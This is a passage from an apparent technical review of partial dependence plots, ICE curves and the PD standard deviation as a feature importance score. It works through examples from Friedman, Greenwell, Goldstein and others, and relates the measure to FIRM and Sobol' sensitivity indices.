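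The timings come from a card fraud data set with 472,432 rows and 397 inputs, and a model of 100 trees with a depth of at most 6. Wettenstein and colleagues had to extend the FastPD software before it could do these tasks.

| Task | scikit-learn, exact | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All curves, 5 grid values** | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| **All curves, 100 grid values** | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
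| **All curves, every split point** | 59.3 minutes | 98 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| **All pairs, 5 grid values each** | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

With the fast methods, a finer grid adds very little computing time. Scikit-learn takes only slightly longer to compute the full PDPs than to compute them at five grid values, presumably because most of the 397 inputs have only a few split points. Woodelf++ is about six times as fast as FastPD here, and more than five times as fast on a second data set with 4.9 million rows. Some of that difference may come from the programming, since one is written in Python and the other in R. The gap is far larger for computing the interactions of every possible set of inputs for every row. Wettenstein and colleagues estimate that FastPD would need 2.9 million years for this, while Woodelf++ needed 275 seconds. FastPD's work doubles with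 each further input that a tree uses, whereas the work of Woodelf++ grows with the depth of the tree.

The comparison is a little unfair to scikit-learn, because most of its users get Friedman's shortcut by default. The shortcut took 3.3 seconds for five grid values on the fraud data. An exact answer now takes only about eleven seconds longer, so for boosted trees of ordinary depth there is little reason to accept an approximation that can be badly wrong.

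### Drawing the curve

For a numerical input, the usual plot is a line through the computed points. A tree ensemble's true curve is a step function, so straight segments between widely spaced points can make a sudden jump look like a gradual rise. For a categorical input, Friedman draws a bar for each category, since a line would suggest an order that the categories may not have.

A curve doesn't show how many cases lie behind each part of it. Friedman therefore marks the deciles, the nine values that divide the cases into ten equal groups, on the horizontal axis. Greenwell's package adds marks for the minimum and maximum. In the example with values 1 to 9 and 100, the marks would crowd together on the left, and a reader would see that the long stretch on the right depends on a single case. Goldstein and colleagues also put a dot on each ICE curve at the row's actual value, so that readers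 can see how far the rest of the curve departs from the real case.

Plots of several inputs are easiest to compare if they share a vertical scale. With separate scales, software stretches each curve to fill its panel, so an input that changes the prediction by 1 per cent looks as important as one that changes it by 50 per cent. Friedman used separate scales, with a warning in the captions. The PD standard deviation also makes inputs comparable, by summarising how much each curve varies in a single number.

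Many plots also shift the curve up or down to make it easier to read, using one of several conventions. The curve in the hand example was 2, 4, 6. Friedman subtracts the curve's average over the data, which gives −2, 0, 2. Woodelf++ subtracts the average prediction for the unaltered rows, 14/3, which gives about −2.7, −0.7, 1.3. Goldstein and colleagues subtract the curve's value at one chosen input value, preferably the lowest or highest. Choosing the lowest gives 0, 2, 4. These shifts don't change the curve's shape or standard deviation, but they do change what the numbers on the vertical axis mean.

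Friedman's plots from a survey of 9,409 shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area combine several of these conventions. The model predicts income from thirteen other answers, and Friedman plots the six most influential. The plots use bars for categorical answers and lines for numerical ones, and each plot is centred on zero. The curve for age rises until 45 to 54 and then falls. Because this model is additive, each plot fully describes what its input contributes to the prediction.

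### Centring ICE curves

Centring does more for ICE curves than for a single PD curve, because it shifts each of them by a different amount. Before centring, the differences in level between rows can hide the differences in shape. If we pin the three lines of the hand example together at x₁ = 1, they become

| | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 | x₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
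| **Row 3** | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The centred curves spread out from a common point, and each curve's height at the right edge is the total change in the output as x₁ goes from 1 to 3. In an additive model, g(x) + h(c), subtracting each curve's value at the chosen point cancels h(c), so every row gives the same centred curve, g(x) minus g at that point. Any spread among the centred curves is therefore a sign of an interaction in the model.

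Goldstein and colleagues centred the curves from a random forest for the Boston housing data. The uncentred curves for the average age of the homes lie stacked on top of each other, which makes it hard to see whether they differ in shape. The centred curves clearly separate, with differences of up to about 14 per cent of the range of home values. They then coloured each curve by the number of rooms and found that the predictions mostly rise with age in districts of larger homes and fall in districts of smaller ones. The PD curve, which averages the two groups, is nearly flat. With hundreds of rows, the lines merge into a solid band, so analysts often draw only a random selection.

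### Plots for two or three inputs

With two inputs, the PD function is a surface over a grid of pairs. A contour map shows the surface with lines of equal height or with colours. A perspective drawing shows its shape more quickly but makes values harder to read. If one of the inputs is categorical, Friedman recommends a row of small plots, one for each category.

Surfaces have more empty space than curves do, because two inputs can each cover their range well and still leave whole corners of the map empty. Greenwell's package can trim the map to the *convex hull* of the data, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. This removes the worst corners, but the hull can still contain large empty areas.

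Partial dependence plots rarely show more than three inputs. Greenwell's three-input example uses a model of ozone levels in Los Angeles over 330 days in 1976. The plot divides the days into four slightly overlapping groups by an air-pressure measurement and gives each group its own coloured map of wind and temperature.

### Reading a real plot: titanium in garnets

The eleven inputs to Friedman's garnet model, for example, are ten chemical concentrations and the type of geological region where the rock was found. Friedman first ranked them by how much the splits on each had improved the fit. Gallium and zirconium ranked well ahead of the others, followed by manganese oxide. He then drew six panels, with the curves for these three inputs in the top row and the surfaces for their three pairs below.

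We can see interactions in the surfaces but not in the three curves, since a PD curve looks much the same whether or not the ICE curves behind it are parallel. To check a surface for an interaction, we can fix one input, follow the surface along the other, and repeat this at a different fixed value. If the two slices have the same shape, the inputs don't interact on that surface. For gallium and zirconium, the slices differ a great deal. Those along gallium are almost flat where zirconium is lowest and get steeper as zirconium increases, and those along zirconium change in the same way as gallium increases. The surface for manganese oxide and zirconium shows a weaker version of this pattern.

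The hand example has the same pattern. The output didn't depend on x₁ when x₂ = 0, and it rose more steeply with x₁ when x₂ = 4 than when x₂ = 2. The PD curve averages these rows, so it was too steep for x₂ = 0 and not steep enough for x₂ = 4. Similarly, the curve for gallium overstates its effect in garnets with very little zirconium and understates it in garnets with a lot.

Each of the six panels has its own vertical scale, so we have to compare the panels by the numbers on their axes rather than by the steepness of their surfaces. Many of the concentrations are also heavily skewed, with most garnets at the low end and a few far above them. The surface may therefore be based on few garnets where gallium and zirconium are both high, which is where their interaction is strongest.

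## How does the standard deviation of the curve measure sensitivity to an input?

In the boosted tree model of house prices in Ames, the curves for overall quality, neighbourhood and living area cover a wide range of predicted prices. The curves for pool quality, the number of kitchens and the area of low-quality floor space are almost flat. Greenwell and colleagues base their measure on this difference. They allow any statistic that measures how far a curve departs from flatness, and recommend the standard deviation as a simple one.

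### The formula

Let the grid for a numerical input have K values, v₁ to v_K, and let m be the plain average of the curve's heights at those values. The PD standard deviation is

I = √( ([PD(v₁) − m]² + … + [PD(v_K) − m]²) / (K − 1) )

For a categorical input, Greenwell and colleagues use a different formula:

I = (highest point of the curve − lowest point) / 4

The curve in the hand example had the heights 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 4, and the squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4. Dividing the sum of the squared distances by K − 1 = 2 gives 4, and the square root of that is I = 2. If the three values of the input were categories, the result would be I = (6 − 2) / 4 = 1.

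In the town example, the standard deviations for height and weight were 0.10 and 0.05. The formula gives 0.14 and 0.07 because it divides by K − 1 = 1, while the earlier calculation divided by 2. The standard deviation for height is still twice that for weight.

The score discards the shape of the curve. A falling curve with heights 6, 4, 2 has the same standard deviation as a rising one with heights 2, 4, 6, and a U-shaped curve can have the same standard deviation as a straight line. Greenwell and colleagues therefore want people to read the score together with the plot. They consider it an advantage that computing the score requires computing the curve first.

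### Linear models

In an additive model, the PD standard deviation equals the standard deviation of the input's own term. In a linear model that term is b × x, where b is the coefficient. Multiplying x by b multiplies its standard deviation by |b|, so

I = |b| × (standard deviation of x)

An input with a large coefficient can therefore have a small score if it barely varies. The score doesn't depend on the input's units. If we measure height in metres instead of centimetres, its coefficient becomes 100 times as large and its standard deviation becomes one hundredth as large.

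Greenwell and colleagues check this on data simulated from

Y = 1 + 3X₁ − 5X₂ + noise

where both inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that all values in that range are equally likely. The standard deviation of such an input is 1/√12, or about 0.289. The PD functions are −1.5 + 3X₁ and 2.5 − 5X₂, so the true scores are 0.866 for X₁ and 1.443 for X₂. From 1,000 simulated cases with very little noise, they obtained estimates of 0.896 and 1.483. The paper prints these two numbers with the labels swapped, so that X₁ appears to have the higher score. The ratio printed right after them, about 1.65 in favour of X₂, is correct and close to the exact 5/3.

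They also relate the score to the t-statistic, which is a coefficient divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). Analysts often rank the terms of a linear model by its absolute value. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the standard error of b is approximately s / (√n × standard deviation of x), where n is the number of cases and s is the typical size of the model's errors. Therefore

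|t| = |b| × (standard deviation of x) × √n / s = I × √n / s

The factor √n / s is the same for every input, so both scores give the same ranking. Greenwell and colleagues state this only for independent inputs that are uniform over the same range, but the derivation requires only that the inputs are uncorrelated and that I reflects how each input varies in the data.

The standard deviation of the curve, I, measures how much the predictions move, while a coefficient's t-statistic measures how sure we can be that the coefficient isn't zero. With 100 times as many cases, every t-statistic becomes about ten times as large, but I stays the same. *Partial Dependence Variance*, a guide to the measure in the Python library alibi, concludes that I captures the significance of each coefficient. This is true only of how the inputs rank, and even the rankings can differ when the inputs are correlated,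 because correlation increases the standard errors but doesn't affect the formula for I.

The t-statistic also has the practical drawback of applying to a term rather than to an input. Greenwell and Boehmke (2020), in *Variable Importance Plots*, fitted a linear model with products of pairs of inputs and removed the least useful terms, which left 21 scores for ten inputs. The PD standard deviation gives one score per input, however many terms the input appears in.

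### FIRM, an earlier measure with a different average

Nine years before the 2018 paper, Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, had proposed a very similar score, which they abbreviate to FIRM. It is the standard deviation of the conditional average M, with each value of the input weighted by how often it occurs:

FIRM = standard deviation of M(X)

The 2018 measure uses the marginal average instead. If the input is independent of the other inputs, the two averages are equal, and the scores match as long as the grid represents the input's distribution.

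For an input with only two values, a and b, which occur with probabilities p_a and p_b, the formula becomes

FIRM = |M(a) − M(b)| × √(p_a × p_b)

In the town, the conditional averages for height were 1.38 and 1.52, and each height occurs half the time, so FIRM is 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07. The PD standard deviation, which also counts the two heights equally, is 0.10. The two measures differ more for weight. The predicted speed averages 1.44 for light adults and 1.46 for heavy ones, so FIRM is only 0.01, although an extra twenty kilograms lowers everyone's prediction by 0.10. Heavy adults in this town tend to be tall, and the effect of their height slightly more than cancels the effect of their weight.

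Zien and colleagues consider this use of correlation a strength. Suppose two inputs are almost identical and each has a standard deviation of 1. The lasso, a method that favours linear models with few non-zero coefficients, might give one input the coefficient w and the other zero. A different method might give each input w/2. The two models make nearly the same predictions, and FIRM scores both inputs close to |w| in either model. The PD standard deviations are |w| and 0 in the first model, and |w|/2 for both inputs in the second. The PD standard deviation describes how a particular formula responds to its inputs, so it depends on the arbitrary way the fitting method divided w between them.

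FIRM can also score things that aren't inputs of the model. Zien and colleagues planted the sequence GATTACA near position 35 in 2,500 random strings of DNA letters, usually with one letter changed, and trained a classifier to distinguish these strings from 2,500 others. The classifier relied mostly on shorter fragments, because a single changed letter destroys the full sequence but leaves some fragments intact. Its internal weights for GATTACA were erratic, but FIRM clearly ranked GATTACA as the most important sequence of its length around the right positions. Partial dependence has no real counterpart, because you can't change whether a string contains GATTACA without changing its fragments.

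However, FIRM is much harder to compute than the PD standard deviation, which needs only predictions. Zien and colleagues call the general calculation infeasible, because limited data contain few cases near each value of an input. They derive formulas for special cases, such as normally distributed inputs, and otherwise suggest fitting a straight line to the expected output and using its slope. That approximation can miss a strong effect, because a straight line fitted to a symmetrical U-shaped curve has a slope of zero.

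Greenwell and his co-authors implemented their measure in the R package vip. The function's name, vi_firm, can be confusing because the function averages over the marginal distribution, unlike FIRM.

### A test with a known answer

For their main test, Greenwell and colleagues used a formula that Friedman had published in 1991:

Y = 10 sin(π x₁ x₂) + 20 (x₃ − 0.5)² + 10 x₄ + 5 x₅ + noise

The data have ten independent inputs, all uniform between 0 and 1. The last five have no effect on Y, so a good score should rank the first five highest. Y depends on x₃ through a U-shaped curve, on x₄ and x₅ linearly, and on x₁ and x₂ through an interaction.

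They simulated 500 cases, with noise of standard deviation 1, and fitted a neural network with one hidden layer of eight units. The network predicted well, accounting for 94% of the variance in the outcome on cases left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.94). They compared the PD standard deviation with two older scores for neural networks, both of which use only the network's connection weights. Olden's method multiplies the weights along each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, and adds up the products. Garson's method uses the same paths but combines the weights differently.

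The standard deviation of the partial dependence curve ranked the five inputs that affect the output above the five that don't. Garson's method ranked x₈, which has no effect, above x₅, and Olden's ranked x₁₀, which also has no effect, above x₂. Both methods ignore the nonlinear activation function in each hidden unit, so their errors on a nonlinear function aren't surprising.

The formula also determines what the scores should be, so we can make the test stricter. Greenwell and Boehmke fitted another kind of model, projection pursuit regression, to 500 cases simulated from the same formula. This model adds up smooth curves, each a function of a weighted sum of the inputs. The table compares its scores with the exact standard deviations of the true PD functions.

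| Input | Exact value | Score from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| **x₄** | 2.89 | 2.93 |
| **x₁** | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| **x₂** | 2.17 | 2.05 |
| **x₃** | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| **x₅** | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| **x₆ to x₁₀** | 0 | 0.06 to 0.18 |

The fitted scores are within about 8 per cent of the exact values for the five real inputs. The other inputs score a little above zero because any wobble in a fitted curve adds to its standard deviation. The fitted score for x₅ is higher than that for x₃, although the exact values are nearly tied and in the opposite order. Seldon's *Feature importance and feature interaction based on partial dependece variance*, a worked example for alibi, repeats the test with a different neural network, also trained on 500 cases, and there x₃ scores higher than x₅. The scores reliably separate large effects from small ones here, but we shouldn't read much into the order of two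 inputs with similar scores.

These conditions strongly favour the measure because the inputs are independent and identically distributed, and the only interaction leaves the curves for x₁ and x₂ far from flat. The older methods also have little chance of outperforming it in this test, since a model with an R² of 0.94 must have learned approximately the right function, and the PD standard deviation is calculated directly from that function's outputs.

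### Houses and wing noise

With real data there is no exact answer, so Greenwell and colleagues compared their score, I, with the one built into tree ensembles, which adds up how much the splits on each input improve the fit. For the Ames model, which predicts the logarithm of the sale price with a cross-validated R² of 91.5 per cent, the two rankings were close. Both had overall quality, neighbourhood and living area in the top three, but neighbourhood and living area swapped places. Part of this difference may arise because I is calculated differently for categories, such as neighbourhood, and numbers, such as living area. The built-in score was exactly zero for two inputs, street type and available utilities, because no tree split on them. Their PD curves must therefore be flat, so I is zero too.

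A more persuasive argument for the measure is that it works for models with no built-in importance score. Greenwell and colleagues also fitted a random forest (an average of many trees grown on random samples of the data) to the Ames houses, then used a simple regression model to combine its predictions with those of the boosted trees. Each tree model has its own importance scores, but there is no obvious way to merge them into scores for the combined model. The PD standard deviation can be computed from the combined model's predictions alone, and it ranked the same three inputs highest.

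They went a step further with data from a NASA experiment on the noise that wings make in a wind tunnel. They let a program choose and combine the models automatically, with a time limit of 15 minutes. The result included 37 boosted tree ensembles, a deep neural network and several other models. The final combination had a cross-validated R² of 95.7 per cent and a typical error of 1.43 decibels. The scores, which are also in decibels, were as follows:

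| Input | I |
|---|---|
| **Frequency of the sound** | 5.48 |
| **Displacement thickness on the suction side** | 3.34 |
| **Chord length (front to back)** | 1.42 |
| **Speed of the air** | 1.12 |
| **Angle of attack** | 0.49 |

As the frequency changes over the grid, the average predicted noise typically lies about 5.5 decibels from its mean, but only half a decibel as the angle changes. Nobody could have found this by inspecting the model's 37 tree ensembles and neural network. The example shows that the calculation works for such a model, but we can't use it to check whether the ranking is right, because there is nothing to compare the ranking with.

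### Which values count, and how much

The formula gives every grid value the same weight, so a value that occurs once in the data counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* lists this as a drawback.

Suppose a model predicts the probability that a borrower will fail to repay a loan, and two of its inputs are whether the borrower has defaulted before and whether the borrower rents a home. Two per cent of borrowers have defaulted before, and a previous default raises the average prediction from 0.10 to 0.50. Half of borrowers rent, and renting raises the average prediction from 0.20 to 0.40. The table gives both scores, with the inputs treated as numbers. The last column uses the factor √(p_a × p_b) from the FIRM formula, applied to the PD curve.

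| Input | Equal weights (the 2018 formula) | Weighted by the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier default** | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| **Renting** | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The ranking reverses, but both columns are valid because they measure different things. Someone who wants to know which inputs account for the differences between predictions in this population should use the data weights, which also connect the measure to Sobol' indices. Someone checking how much an input can change the prediction may prefer equal weights, since an earlier default has a large effect on the prediction for the few people who have one.

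For a continuous input, the weighting depends on the grid. Greenwell and colleagues describe their algorithm with a grid of all the values in the data. If no value occurs twice, each row counts once, so I is weighted by the data. Software usually uses a different grid. The vip package gets its curves from pdp, which by default uses at most 51 evenly spaced points over the input's whole range, according to R-universe's *Introduction to pdp*. By default, alibi uses all the values in the data if there are no more than 100, and otherwise 100 evenly spaced points over the whole range, according to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.pd_variance*. An evenly spaced grid weights the curve as if the input were uniformly distributed, whatever its real distribution.

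The effect can be large. Take a straight-line curve, with 1,000 cases and a slope chosen so that the data-weighted standard deviation is exactly 1. An even grid typically gives these scores:

| Distribution of the input | 51 points over the full range | 100 points from the 5th to the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniform** | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| **Normal (bell curve)** | 1.93 | 0.96 |
| **Exponential (many small values, few large)** | 2.23 | 0.86 |

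In the first column of scores, an exponential input scores more than twice as high as a uniform input that contributes equally to the variation in the predictions. The most extreme cases set the range of the grid, which gives the sparse regions near them as much weight as the dense middle. More data makes this worse, because with 100,000 cases the largest and smallest values of the normal input would be further apart and its score would be about 2.6.

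The last column uses scikit-learn's default grid, which leaves out the tails and happens to bring all three scores fairly close to 1. A grid of quantiles, which pdp offers as an option, also follows the data. Another solution is to weight the points explicitly. The R package effectplots sorts an input's values into bins and weights the curve by the number of cases in each (source file *R/importance.R*, 2025). It reports the variance instead of the standard deviation, so an input with twice the effect gets four times the score.

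With an evenly spaced grid, the score I also depends on the input's scale. If we transform the input, for example by taking its logarithm, and adjust the model to match, the predictions can stay the same. But the evenly spaced points then fall at different places on the curve, so I changes. If the grid consists of all the input's values in the data, I stays the same.

### Too few grid points

Even for a uniform input, an even grid makes the score too high. Suppose the curve is a straight line that rises by R over the input's range. Its true standard deviation is R/√12. With K evenly spaced points that include both ends, the formula gives

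I = (R/√12) × √(K(K + 1)) / (K − 1)

| Number of points K | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 51 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score divided by the true value** | 1.73 | 1.37 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Part of the excess comes from the two end points, which count as much as the inner points even though each has only half as much of the range next to it. The rest comes from dividing by K − 1 instead of K. Dividing by K − 1 is a correction for random samples, which tend to vary less around their own average than around the population's. The grid isn't a random sample, so it doesn't need this correction.

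If every input has the same number of points, the factor is the same for all straight-line curves and doesn't change their ranking. Comparisons become unreliable when some inputs have a coarser grid to save time, or when the scores come from two programs with different settings. The same straight line scores about 13 per cent higher with 10 points than with 51.

### Categories and numbers

Dividing the range by four is a rule of thumb for estimating a standard deviation. As *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* explains, about 95 per cent of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean, so the range of a sample covers roughly four standard deviations. But the range depends on the sample size. For random draws from a normal distribution, the expected range is about 1.1 standard deviations with two draws, 2.3 with five, and four with nearly 30. The rule may therefore suit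 an input with many categories, such as the neighbourhoods of a town, but it gives scores that are too low for inputs with only a few.

The problem is clearest for inputs with two values, such as yes and no. Let d be the difference between the curve's two heights.

| Treatment of the input | Score |
|---|---|
| **As a category, d / 4** | 0.25 d |
| **As a number, d / √2** | 0.71 d |
| **Weighted by the data, if both values are equally common** | 0.50 d |

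The same input in the same model gets a score 2.8 times as high if we code it as 0 and 1 instead of "no" and "yes". In vip, an input counts as categorical only if it is a factor, R's data type for categories (source file *R/vi_firm.R*). In alibi, the user has to list the categorical inputs, and the program treats all others as numeric. Users can easily make this choice by accident while preparing the data.

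A ranking that mixes numerical and categorical inputs is therefore unreliable. In the Ames model, a categorical input such as neighbourhood is scored with a formula that usually gives lower values. The remedy is to use one formula for all inputs, preferably a standard deviation weighted by the data. Users of vip can replace either formula with their own function, according to the manual page *vi_firm*. The formulas in alibi are fixed, but its results include the heights of the curves, from which users can calculate a different score.

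### Units and outliers

The PD standard deviation has the units of the model's output, which are decibels in the wind-tunnel example. The Ames model predicts the logarithm of the price, so a score of 0.10 corresponds to about 10 per cent of the price. For a classifier, vip inherits pdp's option of using log-odds or probabilities, and the choice can change the ranking of the inputs. Comparing raw scores between models with different outputs makes little sense. Zien and colleagues suggest first dividing each score by the standard deviation of the model's predictions, which removes the units.

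Greenwell and colleagues point out that a few extreme values of an input can produce abnormally large swings in the curve. Because the standard deviation squares each distance from the mean, a single swing can dominate the score. They suggest the median absolute deviation as a more robust alternative. To compute it, we find the median height of the curve, then the distance of each height from that median, and then the median of those distances. This measure can remain useful even when almost half of the grid values are badly wrong.

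But the robust version, the median absolute deviation, can also ignore a real effect. Suppose a curve has a height of 0 at nine grid values and 10 at the tenth. Its standard deviation is 3.2, but its median absolute deviation is 0, the same as for an input that the model never uses. Zero is the better answer if the jump comes from one mistyped value in the data, but it is badly wrong if the jump is a steep rise in predicted risk among the sickest patients. No formula can distinguish these situations from the heights alone, so we have to look at the plot and at how many observations support the jump.

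The alibi library accepts either a prediction function or a scikit-learn model. Given a model, it uses a special routine for trees, which presumably relies on Friedman's shortcut. That shortcut more than halved the standard deviation in the example with two correlated inputs. Passing the prediction function takes longer, but alibi then averages over all the rows.

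## How does the measure relate to Sobol' indices and other importance scores?

On Friedman's test function, the exact PD standard deviations are 2.89 for x₄ and 1.44 for x₅. The average output moves twice as much with x₄ as with x₅, but we can't tell from these numbers alone what fraction of the output's variance x₄ accounts for. Sensitivity analysts measure that fraction with the Sobol' index, which Ilya Sobol' introduced in 1990. If the inputs are independent, squaring the PD standard deviation I and dividing by the output's variance gives the index for an input acting alone.

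### Splitting a function into parts

The index comes from the functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance), also known as the Hoeffding–Sobol' decomposition. It writes a function as a sum:

f(x₁, …, xₚ) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + … + f₁₂…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

The constant f₀ is the average output. Each input then has a term of its own, each pair of inputs has an interaction term, and so on up to a term for all p inputs together, which makes 2^p terms. Many different sums would add up to the same function, so we need a rule to fix the terms. For independent inputs, each term is the average output with its own inputs held fixed, minus all the smaller terms that those inputs already have:

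f₀ = E[f(X)]

f₁(x₁) = E[f(x₁, C)] − f₀

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = E[f(x₁, x₂, the other inputs)] − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) − f₀

One example is the product we rebuilt from its PD curves, where one factor was 1 or 3, the other was 2 or 4, and all four combinations were equally common.

| Factors | Output | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | f₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | 2 | 6 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| **1 and 4** | 4 | 6 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
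| **3 and 2** | 6 | 6 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| **3 and 4** | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The variances of the last three columns are 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14, the variance of the output. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* explains why the variances always add up this way when the inputs are independent. We square both sides of the decomposition, subtract f₀² from both, take expectations, and use the fact that a variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean.

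Independence matters in the third step. Squaring a sum produces cross terms such as 2 × f₁ × f₂, and these have to average zero. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, the average of f₁ × f₂ is the average of f₁ times the average of f₂, and both are zero. For f₁ × f₁₂, we can hold x₁ fixed and average over x₂. The interaction term then averages zero, and so does the product. What remains is

Var(f) = V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₚ + V₁₂ + … + V₁₂…ₚ

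where each V, called a partial variance, is the variance of one term.

### The square of the PD standard deviation

The expression E[f(x₁, C)] in the formula for f₁ is the PD function of x₁. So f₁ is the PD function minus a constant, as Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show by writing out all eight terms for three independent inputs. The constant doesn't affect the variance, so

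V₁ = Var(PD(X₁)) = I²

and the first-order Sobol' index, the share of the output's variance due to x₁ acting alone, is

S₁ = V₁ / Var(f) = I² / Var(f)

In the example, the index is 9/14 (64 per cent) for x₁ and 4/14 (29 per cent) for x₂. The interaction accounts for the remaining 7 per cent. Vannucci also interprets the index as the fraction by which we would expect the output's variance to fall if we could fix the input.

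The square of I corresponds to the partial variance, but people sometimes confuse I with its square. Palar and colleagues write that I itself corresponds exactly to the unnormalised first-order effect, although elsewhere in the same paper they clearly distinguish standard deviations from variances. They advise using variances when the contributions have to add up, and standard deviations when the result should be in the units of the output. In the example, the standard deviations of the three terms are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6, while the standard deviation of the output is only 3.7.

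Squaring the PD standard deviation preserves the ranking of the inputs but widens the gaps between them. In the model of material strength from *A Review and Comparison*, one input accounts for about 70 per cent of the variance on its own and the next for about 10 per cent. The first input's Sobol' index is therefore about seven times the second's, but its PD standard deviation is only about 2.6 times as large. Neither ratio is more correct, but a reader who sees only a bar chart of Sobol' indices may well conclude that the second input hardly matters.

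The identity also requires weighting the PD curve by how often each input value occurs, which the 2018 formula doesn't always do. In the example, the PD curve of x₁ has heights 3 and 9, and dividing by K − 1 = 1 gives I² = 18, which is more than the output's total variance. If we treat x₁ as categorical, the formula gives I = 6/4 and I² = 2.25, or 16 per cent of the variance instead of 64. Whether an existing package can be used to get Sobol' indices therefore depends on its grid and its divisor.

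Vannucci's estimator avoids most of this by using a grid of quantiles, with enough points that the divisor is unimportant. It divides by the variance of the model's predictions instead of the variance of the observed outcomes, so random noise in the outcomes doesn't lower the index. The proof that it converges to the right value assumes that the fitted model converges to the true function and that the grid becomes finer as the data grow.

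### A check on Friedman's function

For the test function, we can calculate every partial variance exactly. Each input has a variance of 1/12, so the term 10x₄ has a variance of 100/12, or 8.33, and 5x₅ has a variance of 25/12, or 2.08. The U-shaped term in x₃ has a variance of 2.22. The sine term has a variance of 11.19. x₁ and x₂ each contribute 4.70 of this on their own, and their interaction contributes 1.79. The total variance is about 23.8.

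Palar and colleagues computed Sobol' indices for almost the same function. (Theirs has −5x₅ instead of +5x₅, which makes no difference to the variances.)

| Term | Exact partial variance | Share of the total | Sobol' index reported by Palar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₄** | 8.33 | 0.350 | 0.348 |
| **x₁** | 4.70 | 0.197 | 0.195 |
| **x₂** | 4.70 | 0.197 | 0.198 |
| **x₃** | 2.22 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
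| **x₅** | 2.08 | 0.087 | 0.086 |
| **x₁ with x₂** | 1.79 | 0.075 | 0.076 |

The values agree to within 0.002 everywhere. The reported PD standard deviation for x₄ is 2.908, whose square is 8.46, slightly above 8.33. An evenly spaced grid of about 200 points would produce an excess this large, so the grid is probably the cause.

### The total index

The first-order index leaves out interactions. To include them, sensitivity analysts use the total Sobol' index, which adds up the partial variances of all the terms in which an input appears:

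T₁ = (V₁ + V₁₂ + V₁₃ + … + V₁₂…ₚ) / Var(f)

In the product example, the total indices are (9 + 1)/14, or 71 per cent, and (4 + 1)/14, or 36 per cent. They add up to more than 100 per cent because the interaction counts towards both inputs. In Friedman's function, the total index of x₁ is (4.70 + 1.79)/23.83, or 0.272, compared with a first-order index of 0.197. For x₃, x₄ and x₅ the two indices are equal, because these inputs don't interact with other inputs.

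The total index is also the share of the variance we would expect to remain if we knew every input except this one. So we can compute it by drawing a new value of x₁, keeping the other inputs as they are, and recording how much the output changes. Half the average squared change is the numerator of T₁. In the example, a new draw changes x₁ half the time. The output then moves by 4 if the other factor is 2, and by 8 if it is 4. The average squared change is ½ × (16 + 64)/2 = 20, and half of that is 10, as before.

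I² contains no information about the gap between the two indices. Measures based on ICE curves do, and they belong with the discussion of interactions. PD curves are also an inefficient way to estimate the indices if the curves themselves aren't needed. Vannucci describes a widely used design that estimates all the first-order and total indices from N(p + 2) model evaluations, where N is the sample size and p is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and a sample of 1,000, that is 12,000 evaluations, while ten PD curves with 30 grid points and 1,000 rows each take 300,000.

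### Why the identity fails when inputs are dependent

When the inputs are dependent, the cross terms no longer average zero, so the partial variances don't add up to the variance of the output. The PD function and the conditional average also come apart, and the usual definition of the first-order index uses the conditional one. Take the model x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are normal with variance 1 and have correlation r. I is 1 for each input whatever the correlation, but the indices change a great deal. These are the values for either input:

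| | r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variance of the output** | 2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| **I² / Var(f)** | 0.50 | 0.26 | 5.00 |
| **First-order index, from the conditional average** | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Total index** | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With a correlation of −0.9, the inputs mostly cancel each other out, and I² is five times the variance of the output, so it can't be a share of that variance. With a correlation of 0.9, the first-order indices add up to 1.9 and the total indices to 0.1, although the total index is supposed to include everything in the first-order one. *Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings* (2023) cites a 2016 result that the total index can be smaller than the first-order index. Analysts can still estimate Sobol' indices in these cases, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes,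 but can no longer interpret them as percentages of the variance.

The identity holds again if we shuffle the column of x₁, which makes x₁ independent of the complement inputs. The PD function stays the same because it averages over the same complement values. I² divided by the variance of the predictions on the shuffled data is then a share between 0 and 1. For r = −0.9, shuffling raises the variance from 0.2 to 2, and the share is 0.5. Herren and colleagues make a similar point about the functional ANOVA in general, which doesn't need independent inputs as long as we compute the averages as if they were independent. However, the share describes a population that doesn't exist. Each input also needs its own shuffle, so the shares of different inputs needn't be consistent with each other.

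Other researchers keep the real population and change the decomposition. In the generalised functional ANOVA, each term must be uncorrelated only with functions of some, but not all, of its own inputs, so the terms for x₁ and x₂ may be correlated with each other. Bastian and Rabitz describe indices that split each term's contribution into a structural part, from its variance, and a correlative part, from its covariances with the other terms. In the example with r = −0.9, each input has a structural index of 5 and a correlative index of −4.5, which gives 0.5 in total. The structural index here is I² / Var(f), because the centred PD function is still the one-input term in an additive model.

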